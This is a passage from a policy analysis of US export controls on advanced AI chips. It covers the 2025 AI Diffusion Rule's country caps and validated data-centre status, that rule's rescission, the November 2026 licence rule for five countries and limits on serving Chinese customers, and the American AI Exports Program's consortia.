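| Ordinary licences | The whole country | 790 million through 2027 | 49,900 | Yes |
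| Ordinary licences, with a government agreement | The whole country | Up to 1,580 million through 2027 | 99,800 | Yes |
| National validated end user | One company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000 to 320,000 | No |
| Universal validated end user | One company from a top-tier country | 7% of its own total in any one middle-tier country | Depends on the company | No |

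The small-order exception let a university, hospital or company buy chips without a licence if it signed a statement and the seller informed BIS. The White House expected this to cover the overwhelming majority of orders. BIS applied the limit to a whole corporate group, so a company couldn't exceed it by ordering through subsidiaries. Sales through distributors didn't qualify, presumably because the final owner is harder to trace.

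But BIS did not limit the number of unrelated buyers. Thirty of them could have imported 51,000 H100s in one year, slightly more than the country cap allowed in three. The chips would have been spread among thirty owners, which mattered because BIS was mainly worried about large clusters that could train the most advanced models. Spreading them out was less of a safeguard against smuggling, since a smuggler could collect chips from several small buyers.

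Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards the country's cap. BIS would presume approval until licensed chips reached 790 million TPP, and then refuse further applications. Chips exported before 2025 didn't count, and neither did chips that had broken or left the country. India and Malta had the same cap. BIS reserved no share for hospitals or government agencies, so a few early buyers could have taken most of a country's allowance.

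A government could raise its cap by up to 100% through an agreement with Washington. According to the fact sheet, such an agreement would align the country's policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy with those of the United States. The agreements did not involve money, and Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* notes that the rule never required anyone to invest in American AI infrastructure.

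BIS also involved companies in the negotiations. It asked licence applicants that wanted more chips than the cap allowed to name the foreign officials who could discuss an agreement. A Malaysian data-centre company short of chips would have had good reason to press its government to sign. Hirschman had described this kind of lobbying eighty years earlier.

### What a validated company had to accept

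A validated end user is a company that BIS has vetted in advance so that suppliers can ship to it without a licence for each order. BIS created two versions of this status for AI data centres. The national version was open to companies from any country outside the bottom tier and covered one country at a time. The universal version was open only to companies based in top-tier countries and covered data centres almost anywhere.

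National status came with by far the largest allowance. BIS set the quarterly limits so that each company would remain about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models. Several companies in the same country could qualify, each with its own limit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited the Emirati technology group G42 as a possible applicant, and saw the extra chips as an incentive for foreign firms to adopt American standards.

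The conditions were demanding. Some concerned the building itself, which needed round-the-clock guards or an intrusion detection system and could have no windows in the server area. The company had to:

- meet a US government cybersecurity standard, with an outside assessor certifying this each year
- report twice a year on how many chips it had and where they were
- show that its chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers
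- give BIS a list of its customers and open its records and facilities to audits
- keep the chips out of military, surveillance and censorship work that BIS had ruled out
- avoid training the most powerful closed models outside the top tier without permission.

The company also had to show that it no longer depended on advanced AI chips or networking equipment from Chinese suppliers. This exclusivity clause resembled the one discussed earlier but bound only the company, not the whole country. A government could therefore still have hedged by letting one firm build an all-American data centre and asking an unrelated firm to run a cluster of Huawei chips. Supporters put more weight on the clause. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* argues that validated status encouraged middle-tier firms to align with the American AI ecosystem and leave the Chinese one.

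The rule is inconsistent on whether the company's government had to agree to anything. The provisions on applications allow for assurances between the two governments before BIS grants national status, but do not require them. The guidelines attached to the rule make an arrangement between the governments a condition of eligibility, and allow BIS to revoke the company's status if either government withdrew. A company that had met every condition could therefore have lost its supply because of a dispute between governments.

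### One million chips and the 7% limit

Universal status gave American cloud companies a large advantage. Suppose that one of them owns chips equivalent to one million H100s. The rule limited where it could put them:

- At least 500,000 had to stay in the United States.
- At most 250,000 could go to countries outside the top tier.
- At most 70,000 could go to any one of those countries.

Malaysia could license about 50,000 H100s for local companies through 2027. It could also host 70,000 that belonged to this one American company, and these would not count towards Malaysia's cap. If three companies of the same size each used their full allowance, Malaysia would host 210,000 of their chips. Rhodium Group described partnerships with vetted cloud companies as a way for middle-tier countries to get around the cap.

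The advantage depended on a company's size, because 7% of its chips exceeds the country cap only if it owns more than about 714,000 H100s. A smaller American operator would have been more tightly limited than Malaysia itself. The White House suggested in its fact sheet that the 7% allowance would likely amount to hundreds of thousands of chips. A company would need almost three million chips in total to place that many in a single country, so the White House probably meant all its foreign sites together.

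The percentages also tied a U.S. company's expansion abroad to its expansion at home. A company at its 7% limit in Malaysia could put another 7,000 chips there only if it added 100,000 in total, at least half of them in the United States. French and Japanese operators faced the same 25% and 7% limits but didn't have to keep half their chips at home.

Having chips on its territory does not give a host government control over them. Local firms may get faster service, and the data centre brings some jobs and tax revenue, but the American operator decides who can use the chips and must follow orders from Washington. BIS seems to have considered that a host might try to take the chips, because it required validated companies to have procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips".

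### What the rule did to bargaining power

Before the rule, a Malaysian company could order as many chips as Nvidia was willing to sell it. It could compete with Microsoft or Google for local customers, and the government could use that competition to get better terms. The cap would have weakened the local company's position. Once licensed chips reached the limit, a government that wanted more computing power would have had to invite a foreign operator, get a local company through American vetting or sign an agreement with the United States.

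The 25% limit also made middle-tier countries compete with each other. The company with a million chips could place its full allowance of 250,000 in four of about 150 countries. Governments could have offered it cheap electricity or tax breaks, and a record of cooperation with Washington might also have helped. The limits also gave host countries some bargaining power, since a company that had reached 7% in Malaysia had to look elsewhere to keep growing outside the top tier.

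Washington had more leverage over some governments than others. Signing an agreement would have doubled a country's cap of 50,000 chips, which was worth nothing to a country that wanted only 20,000. A country that wanted 90,000 would have gained 40,000 by signing, unless it was content to let American companies host them. The offer therefore mattered mainly to states with large ambitions, such as the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India, which can also afford alternatives.

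The rule was more precise than most promises of supply, but BIS gave no figures beyond 2027 and left later allowances to an annual review. A data centre's building and power lines last for decades, while a government that signed an agreement to fill one with chips would have known its allowance for less than three years. It would also have known that a new president could abandon the scheme.

### A fixed cap and faster chips

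BIS set the country cap in TPP, so it allowed fewer chips the more powerful they were. The last row of this table uses a hypothetical chip with twice the TPP of a B200.

| Chip | TPP | Chips within the country cap | Chips within the small-order limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 158,253 | 5,388 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 49,924 | 1,699 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 21,944 | 747 |
| Invented successor | 72,000 | 10,972 | 373 |

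The total computing power in each column is roughly the same, so a country lost none by buying B200s. A cap of 50,000 chips of any kind would have let a country more than double the computing power it could import by switching from H100s to B200s. Counting TPP therefore made sense if BIS wanted to limit the size of training clusters.

The country cap stayed fixed, but BIS raised the limit for a national validated end user from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027, because it expected the largest clusters to grow at about that rate. At first, a country could license 25% more computing power than one validated company could hold. By 2027, it could license less than a sixth as much, or under a third with the doubling.

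Each quarter, this increased the pressure to seek validated status. It also meant that a country that stayed within its cap would fall further behind, whatever it had promised. Rhodium Group argued that the caps and ratios defied market logic in some cases and risked becoming obsolete.

A careful buyer could have stretched the allowance a little. An H200, with its faster memory, used no more of the cap than an H100. Rhodium Group also noted that chips below the control threshold didn't count toward the cap. These included the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China.

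### The argument over the design

The rule was meant to have the world's AI run "on American rails", as the fact sheet put it, without moving the largest training clusters overseas. BIS argued that every export of advanced chips carries some risk of theft or diversion, and that the risk is most serious for the most advanced models. Companies in middle-tier countries could still use those models over the internet, since the rule placed no new limits on such access. BIS expected them to get most of the economic benefits while the chips needed to build the models stayed in safer places.

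In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the think tank RAND, Heim (2025) explained that the framework used computing power as a "strategic leverage point" to shape how AI spreads. According to Rhodium Group, restricting exports everywhere and then granting exemptions allowed BIS to make data-centre companies report where their chips were, including companies in friendly countries that had not previously had to tell it.

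Nvidia objected before the rule was published in the Federal Register. Its vice-president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, complained that the administration had drafted it in secret and that it would weaken American competitiveness. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, criticised officials for rushing it out days before a change of president. The administration replied that it had spent ten months consulting companies, members of Congress and allied governments. BIS also allowed 120 days for comments, although this was less useful to companies because the rule was already final in most respects.

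Alan Estevez, the BIS chief, defended the rule the day after its release. The National's *US Commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms* (2025) quotes him as saying that US chip controls had "all been about" impeding China's ability to build threatening language models. Critics could reasonably ask why that required a cap on chip exports to Portugal. The drafters' answer was that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in a range of uncontrolled countries to buy chips, so a shorter list of suspect countries would just send them elsewhere. This is a good argument for worldwide reporting but a weaker one for the caps, since 40,000 chips can be smuggled out of a country that is still under its limit.

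Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar distinction in February 2025. He supported the security standards for data centres but wanted the new administration to remove the numerical limits on middle-tier countries. He argued that customers there would doubt whether they could get enough American technology and would turn to China instead, much as they had with 5G networks. Microsoft had an obvious interest in selling more cloud services abroad, but its position is still informative because it objected to the caps even though it could probably have met the security standards more easily than its smaller competitors.

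Oracle's executive vice-president, Ken Glueck, went further, claiming that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80% and hand it to the Chinese. That figure seems closer to the share of countries outside the top tier than to those countries' share of chip purchases. Most data-centre capacity was in the United States and other top-tier countries, which could keep buying chips.

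In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Harithas (2025) argued that this reply greatly understated the effect on fast-growing markets. The paper names India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Malaysia, which had been on track to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026. A cap that affects only a few countries can still do a lot of damage if they are the ones with the most room to grow.

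Harithas expected middle-tier countries to look for a "Third Way", building a functional mid-tier alternative that gave them enough independence without trying to match American technology. The caps would push them towards open-weight models, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek was releasing some of the best. The rule was meant to lock in the American lead, but it might then help China lead a rival ecosystem.

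This is the most serious objection to the caps, but open-weight models don't solve a shortage of chips. A government that adopts a DeepSeek model still needs processors to run it, and in 2025 China had few to spare for export. More efficient models would have made the cap less restrictive, because a country could do more with 50,000 chips. The objection is stronger in the longer term, since engineers who spend years adapting Chinese models would find it easier to adopt Chinese chips once those became available.

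The two sides also had different periods in mind, so both could have been right. Chinese AI chips were a poor alternative to American ones in 2025, so supporters of the rule could expect most states to accept its terms, at least until 2027. Critics were thinking about the following decade, when Chinese chips might be much better and governments would remember being placed in the middle tier.

Critics also complained about the rule's complexity. Even the Carnegie Endowment, which had explained in January why the rule would restrict most buyers less than it appeared to, called it a "complex regulation" in May. The small-order exception spared most buyers the details, but a company that wanted 5,000 chips had to decide whether to use part of its country's cap, apply for validated status or rent from an American cloud, and each choice had different consequences for its government.

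Some analysts later rejected the general approach. In a July 2025 report, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) called restrictive policies "compute containment" and recommended "AI diplomacy" instead.

### What could be observed

BIS did set up some of the systems needed to administer the rule. According to *New BIS License Types C76*, officials added codes to the export declaration system for shipments to both kinds of validated user. BIS also opened a public page, described in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), to track how much of each country's cap had been used.

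The regulations had a space for listing countries that had earned a higher cap through an agreement. CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) shows that it was still blank in July 2025. This does not mean that governments had rejected the offer. They had only four months before BIS stopped enforcement, and the new administration had signalled that it intended to repeal the rule, so it made sense to wait.

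The rule also drew a smaller public response than the arguments in Washington might suggest, with 67 comments by May 16 (Federal Register, 2025). One was *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from FDD, a think tank that takes a hard line on China. It is dated May 15, two days after BIS gave up on enforcing the rule.

No country reached its cap, and no cloud company had to move chips to stay below 7%. The rule itself therefore never tested the predictions that middle-tier states would turn to China, or that they would accept American security standards in exchange for more chips. BIS did not remove everything, and the guidelines for validated data centres were still in the Code of Federal Regulations on August 26, 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*.

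## From rescission to the licence rule of November 2026

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule on May 13, 2025, it cited the burden on American companies and the harm to relations with second-tier countries. It promised a replacement but, as Morrison Foerster notes, did not fully settle its form. BIS published its next general rule on chip exports in November 2026, and that rule singled out five countries.

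### What the May 2025 announcement changed

BIS stopped enforcing the rule but left its worldwide licence requirement in the regulations, so a company that shipped 5,000 H100s to India without a licence was relying on BIS to keep its promise not to enforce that requirement.

The law firm O'Melveny listed India, Switzerland, Singapore, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that companies could keep shipping to without the caps. But Saudi and Emirati buyers still needed licences, as they had since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the older controls on certain Middle Eastern countries remained. Kirkland (2025) traces the rules still in effect to a series that BIS issued between October 2022 and December 2024.

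The United States therefore gave up its new leverage over countries like Poland and Switzerland but kept its older leverage over the Gulf monarchies, which wanted far more chips. It could bargain with the monarchies one deal at a time, with no published allowance for them to cite.

On the same day, BIS warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips. It also told exporters that a customer offering remote access to large amounts of computing power could be a warning sign they had to look into before shipping.

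### Two drafts that came to nothing

In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule requiring licences for AI chips bound for Malaysia and Thailand. The draft would have let companies from the United States and some friendly countries keep shipping without a licence for a few months. The department did not issue that rule, but BIS included both countries among the five covered by its licence rule of November 2026.

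Reuters described a much broader draft in March 2026. Officials were considering licences for chip exports worldwide, with lighter treatment for small orders. For orders of 200,000 chips or more, the buyer's country might have to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft later that month.

The threshold for investment was high. If the chips were B200s, 200,000 of them would have a combined TPP of 7.2 billion, about nine times the Diffusion Rule's cap for a whole country. Very few states could have considered such an order, and those that could, such as the United Arab Emirates, tend to have large investment funds. Under the draft, part of what these states gave in return for access would have been money instead of policy commitments.

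This might have suited both sides. A Gulf government would probably find it easier to finance a data centre in Texas than to change its policy towards China. But a state that pays for access has less reason to also accept political conditions, and its investments in the United States would give it American business partners who could lobby on its behalf. Hirschman's argument about dependent companies applies to these partners too.

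### H200 sales to China

The bureau's January 2026 rule, which opened case-by-case review to H200 sales to China, attached several conditions. According to the text in the Federal Register:

- shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the amount of that chip shipped to customers in the United States
- production for China could not take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users
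- the Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers so that banned parties could not use the chips remotely.

Each shipment also had to undergo independent testing in the United States before export. This allowed the government to collect money on chips made in Taiwan, because a separate presidential proclamation put a 25% tariff on such chips when they entered the country. The tariff on a chip valued at $30,000 would be $7,500. (The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains the roundabout arrangement.)

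The volume cap was generous. If Nvidia shipped one million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-tier country such as India license about 50,000 chips of the same TPP through 2027, or twice that with an agreement. But the cap tightens as a chip ages, because American customers switch to newer chips and add little to the total that determines China's share.

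Partners still had an advantage over China. They could buy the B200, which exceeds the limits in the January rule, and they paid no tariff on chips shipped directly from Asia. But the January rule made partnership less valuable, because some of its value had come from having what China could not get. If a government had turned away Chinese customers to please Washington, those companies could now apply to buy H200s themselves.

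The conditions on supply may have mattered more to partners during a shortage. They protected American customers, but not customers in Japan or Saudi Arabia, from delays caused by sales to China. A Japanese company could in principle have had to wait for H200s while Nvidia filled a Chinese order. This resembles the nuclear fuel shortage of 1974, when foreign customers learned that complying with American terms did not secure them a place in the queue.

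### Chinese-owned buyers abroad

The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had also created legal uncertainty about an older licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau. This requirement dated from November 2023, as *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains, but the Diffusion Rule had moved it, for the most powerful chips, to another section of the regulations. An exporter could therefore argue that BIS had stopped enforcing this requirement too.

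The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected that reading on May 31, 2026, more than a year after the original announcement. It reasoned that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise of non-enforcement did not cover it (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). In the same guidance, BIS wrote that bona fide data-centre operators did not have to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice".

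The guidance concerned companies that bought chips, but a Chinese company could still rent them from a Malaysian or Singaporean owner. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations.

### Licences for five countries

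The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to restrict these rentals in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule applies during the public comment period, which ends on January 19, 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026) carries a Reuters report that the Commerce Department was under pressure over chip smuggling, and that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before meeting Xi Jinping, whom he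 was about to meet that week. A recipient state could reasonably wonder whether a later bargain with Beijing would change the terms again.

One part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS judged that all five present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

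Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in the five countries if the supplier meets certain reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly. The exemption is more generous than the Diffusion Rule, which would have barred a large American cloud company from placing more than 7% of its computing power in any one middle-tier country. The exemption does not extend to companies from allied countries. A Japanese company building a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence for its chips, although Japan was in the top tier under the Diffusion Rule and restricts its own exports to China.

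Small local buyers may be worse off than under the Diffusion Rule, which let a university or company in a middle-tier country order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule removed several of the old licence exceptions, apparently including this one. If so, a Malaysian university that wants 50 H100s now has to apply for a licence.

### The limit on serving Chinese customers

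The other main part of the rule applies to data centres everywhere, including those of American companies. A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

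BIS defines a significant volume as more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, so a data centre can provide 758 H100s without crossing the limit. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, those chips would need almost four years to train a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. They could run about 150 copies of the finished model, enough for a substantial business. The limit therefore restricts training a large model much more than using one.

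An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing its chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a single whole. But a Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators. Those chips would be poorly suited to training one large model, which needs fast connections, but they could still serve many users. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the counting method to be important issues in the public comments.

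BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what each person sees, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares some of the biggest Chinese customers of foreign data centres, but compliance is hard to check. An H100 used to rank videos can also train a language model, and the data centre's operator may not be able to tell which it is doing without inspecting the customer's work.

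BIS will review applications for other uses case by case. Under the November rule, a Malaysian data centre must apply before renting a Chinese company the equivalent of 760 H100s. Oddly, its application gets the same kind of review as the Chinese company's own application to import H200s under the January rule. The US government may prefer direct sales to China because it collects a tariff on them, although it has less control over chips in China than in Malaysia.

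### Existing data centres and the 90-day deadline

The limit also covers chips that were already abroad. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after importing its chips, its owner or operator must obtain a licence. A data centre that was already doing so has until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain one. Otherwise it must stop or "face future export restrictions", in the rule's words.

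Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable. Operators had bought their chips and signed up Chinese customers while BIS still held that cloud computing was not an export. Wiley judges that the new rule narrows this position considerably but leaves part of it in place. A court might eventually have to decide how far a regulator of goods can control what their owner does with them years later, but few operators are likely to risk their supply of new chips by challenging BIS.

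The deadline confirms to host governments that American conditions can change after a data centre opens. A Malaysian operator may have planned its building, power contract and loans around Chinese customers, and BIS can now withhold permission to serve them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 had a similar effect on states that had already built reactors.

BIS made the rule hard for companies to avoid, even if they combine the chips with other parts. American regulations often exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American components make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster notes that companies can't rely on this exemption if they know the chips will be put to a prohibited use.

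### Penalties for states

Most export controls punish companies. In the November rule, BIS also threatened governments. It wrote that the Commerce Department would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider consequences such as restrictions on imports from those countries, new licence requirements for chips, and a lower status in the American export control system. The department could also temporarily ban exports to particular foreign companies or put them on the Entity List, a blacklist of buyers for whom suppliers need a special licence.

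Import restrictions would affect far more than AI. Malaysia and Thailand sell large amounts of electronics to the United States, so a dispute about one data centre could threaten factories with no connection to it. This is a stronger threat than a chip ban alone, since a government might accept losing some AI projects but not its largest export market. It also makes depending on American trade in general riskier.

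BIS did not define toleration, so it is unclear whether the term covers a state that has no law against diversion, one that has a law but rarely enforces it, or one that enforces its law well but still misses a clever smuggler. Officials in Washington can treat these cases very differently, but a government trying to comply would want to know in advance which efforts they will accept.

The blacklist came into use within days. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that on November 24 the United States listed the Singaporean company Megaspeed and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. American and Singaporean authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Listing companies does less harm to everyone else than restricting a whole country, but smugglers can register new companies faster than BIS can list them. A country-wide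 licence requirement makes each new company apply for a licence before it receives any chips.

### Local chip designers and the formal repeal

The November rule also affects states that want to design their own AI chips. A foundry that receives an order for an advanced processor must presume that the processor is a controlled AI chip for data centres unless the foundry can show otherwise. BIS reduced the ways of overcoming this presumption for designers in places where AI chips need a licence, which now include the five countries. A Malaysian designer could therefore find it harder to get a chip made in Taiwan, even if it uses no American designs. In the earlier model of hedging, this raises d, the cost of keeping a second supplier, for a state that hopes to build its own.

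BIS finally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule at the same time. It removed the worldwide licence requirement and the classification for the weights of powerful closed models, whose status had been unclear since May 2025. It restored the earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which cover security and missile concerns, and for D:5. It kept an exception that helps companies manufacture advanced chips abroad.

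### How the sorting changed

| | Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| What places a country in a group | BIS's view of its safeguards against diversion and of whether its firms would use AI in line with shared interests | BIS's view of diversion risk for the five countries; older security and embargo lists for others |
| Size of the restricted middle group | About 150 countries | Five, besides those on the older lists; Commerce can add more |
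| How BIS limits supply | A cap for each country, with separate allowances for vetted companies | Individual licences, without a published cap |
| What a country can do to move | Sign an agreement to raise its cap by up to 100%; no set route to the top tier | No set route off the list; tolerating evasion can bring worse terms |
| Who benefits | Buyers in the top tier and large American cloud companies | American companies in the five countries, and buyers in former middle-tier states such as Poland and India |

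The new rule also sorts buyers by nationality. The next table shows who generally needs a licence for advanced chips, leaving aside blacklisted companies and data centres that exceed the limit on Chinese customers.

| Destination | American company | Local company | Chinese-owned company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, Japan or India | No | No | Yes |
| Malaysia, Brazil or another of the five | No, with reporting | Yes | Yes |
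| Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In practice, this is a tier system, though BIS presents it as a measure against diversion. Companies in different countries face different terms for the same chip, and officials can move a country down. But the tiers no longer follow political loyalty very closely, if they ever did. Thailand and Brazil are major non-NATO allies of the United States, a status that brings some military privileges, and Singapore hosts American ships and aircraft.

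It is not clear why BIS chose these five countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence. The Megaspeed case helps explain the choice of Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but not of Brazil.

The lack of evidence weakens the rule as a way of influencing governments. Malaysia told its data centres to comply within days, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), but BIS has not published what would get a country off the list. If supply is worth 100 and policing costs 20, as in the earlier example, raising a Malaysian company's chance of a licence from 60% to 70% would bring a gain of only 10, which would not cover the cost of stricter policing. The threat of import restrictions could still make policing worthwhile,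 but then Malaysia would be acting to protect its other exports and would have no added reason to rely on American chips.

BIS could strengthen the incentive by promising to review each country every year against published measures, such as how often its customs officers inspect chip shipments and whether its courts convict smugglers. BIS would lose some discretion, and a government might improve its scores without stopping much smuggling. But a country that could get off the list by scoring well would have a reason to cooperate beyond avoiding further punishment.

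A short list offends fewer governments than the Diffusion Rule did. Poland, for example, no longer ranks below Germany. The burden falls instead on a few countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, which Harithas had named among the fast-growing markets where caps would do the most damage.

The Diffusion Rule warned that restricting only some countries would send Chinese buyers to others. The November rule partly addresses this because its limit on serving Chinese companies applies worldwide. Smugglers who want the chips themselves can still move to a country that isn't on the list, and the Commerce Secretary can then add that country. Local companies there would need licences even if they had nothing to do with the smuggling. A government planning a large data centre in the Philippines, for example, therefore has to allow for the possibility that smuggling could change its terms.

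## Selling a whole package: the American AI Exports Program

The United States also tries to win customers by making its technology easier to buy. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which directed the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" packages abroad that combine hardware, data tools, models, security and applications in a single offer. According to a Federal Register notice from October 2025, the order was meant to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

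Suppose a health ministry wants software that helps doctors read X-rays. It needs a model, computers to run the model, labelled scans to test it on, protection for patients' records and a program that works with the hospitals' existing systems. A ministry with few engineers may struggle to buy these separately and make them work together. If a Chinese company offers the whole system with a loan, the ministry might accept even though American companies make better versions of most of the parts.

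The Commerce Department responded with the American AI Exports Program, which it renamed the American SI Exports Program after the White House adopted the term "super intelligence".

### What a package must contain

The first call for proposals ran from April 1 to June 30, 2026, under rules set out in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). The agency promotes American exports and belongs to the same department as BIS, which restricts them. Companies had to apply as a consortium able to supply all five layers of the "stack".

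| Layer | What it covers | Main rule on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services | At least 51% American content, with exceptions |
| 2. Data | Tools for collecting, cleaning and labelling data | No consortium member from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China |
| 3. Models | AI models and the systems built around them | Owner at least 51% American, with exceptions |
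| 4. Security | Protection for the models, data and equipment | Same as for data |
| 5. Applications | Software for a particular use, such as medicine or farming | Same as for data |

In each layer, the company that supplies the most by value must belong to the consortium. One company, the "anchor member", leads the group and deals with the government. It must be American and can't have a foreign parent.

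The consortium must be able to supply every layer, but a customer can choose to buy only some of them. Cloud services also count as hardware, so a package doesn't have to include chips installed in the customer's country. The software company Salesforce, for example, offers its own cloud system on infrastructure in the United States, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). A government that buys such a package gets AI services without hosting a data centre or applying for a chip licence.

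### American content and foreign partners

The 51% rule for hardware counts value from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services. This is awkward for AI chips because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's in Taiwan, and it is unclear how much of Nvidia's design work would count.

A consortium can make up for servers with too little American content by including other American equipment. Suppose its hardware is worth $100 million, of which $70 million is servers with 30% American content, contributing $21 million. If the other $30 million is cooling and storage equipment made entirely in the United States, the American content reaches $51 million and the package meets the target. The rule is only a presumption, so Commerce can select a package that falls short or reject one that meets the target.

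Foreign companies can join a consortium, but normally they can't be the main hardware supplier or own the models. Commerce can make an exception for a "National Champion Enterprise", a foreign company that fills one of these roles in a package for its own country. The French developer Mistral could therefore supply the models in a package for France, but it couldn't be the national champion in a package for Morocco.

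The exception lets a state keep its own supplier in one layer of the package. That may make the rest easier to accept for a government that wants American chips but has promised voters a domestic AI industry. But the exception doesn't help that supplier grow abroad, and a country without a strong AI company gets nothing from it.

The rules for open-weight models are looser. A model with a foreign owner can qualify if an American company installs, adapts and supports it, but not if its developer is Chinese. That rules out many of the best open-weight models, including those from DeepSeek. The ban applies to what the consortium supplies. The call does not require customers to promise not to install a Chinese model themselves later, so it demands less exclusivity than the Diffusion Rule did of validated data-centre companies.

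Chinese companies also can't be members, subcontractors or local partners. But applicants have to disclose hardware from companies in countries of concern, which suggests a package could still include some Chinese-made equipment. A complete ban would be difficult because data centres use a lot of ordinary electrical equipment that China makes cheaply.

### What selection brings

Commerce puts the selected packages on what it calls a menu. American trade officials, who work in about 80 foreign markets, can then present them to governments and companies. A selected consortium may also receive:

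- introductions to foreign officials and support for its bids
- a place at official events
- priority when BIS reviews its export licence applications
- priority referral to the federal agencies that finance exports.

None of this is a contract, and under the call, selection guarantees neither a licence nor a loan. Officials decide which benefits to provide "when in the U.S. interest". They can also support a competing consortium or a company outside the program.

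Priority licence review helps more in some countries than in others. Saudi and Emirati buyers need a licence for advanced chips, so a faster decision could save a consortium months. In Malaysia, priority review helps mainly if a local company will own the chips, because American companies are exempt under the November rule. A consortium selling to an Indian company usually gains nothing because the chips don't need a licence. A faster review doesn't make approval more likely, at least officially.

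The formal benefits all go to American sellers. A recipient state gets a more convenient and perhaps cheaper offer, but no assurance that supply will continue. In the earlier model, the program can raise V_L, the value of American supply, but does little to raise p, the reliability of that supply, so it leaves the case for a Chinese backup unchanged.

Commerce could change this by attaching a promise to each package, such as a guaranteed supply of replacement chips for five years if the customer complies with the security terms. This would require BIS to give up some of its freedom to change the rules, which it seems reluctant to do.

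### The 33 consortia

Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce had planned to check each one for completeness within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days. If every application had arrived complete on the last day, the last decisions would have come around September 19. Commerce announced the first selections on November 16, about two months later.

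The Commerce Department chose 33 consortia, or 42% of the applications. Several companies lead more than one consortium, so there are only 19 lead companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). They include Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake and the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks. Armada (2026), which describes itself as a "sovereign" AI infrastructure company, announced that Commerce had named it a "priority team leader".

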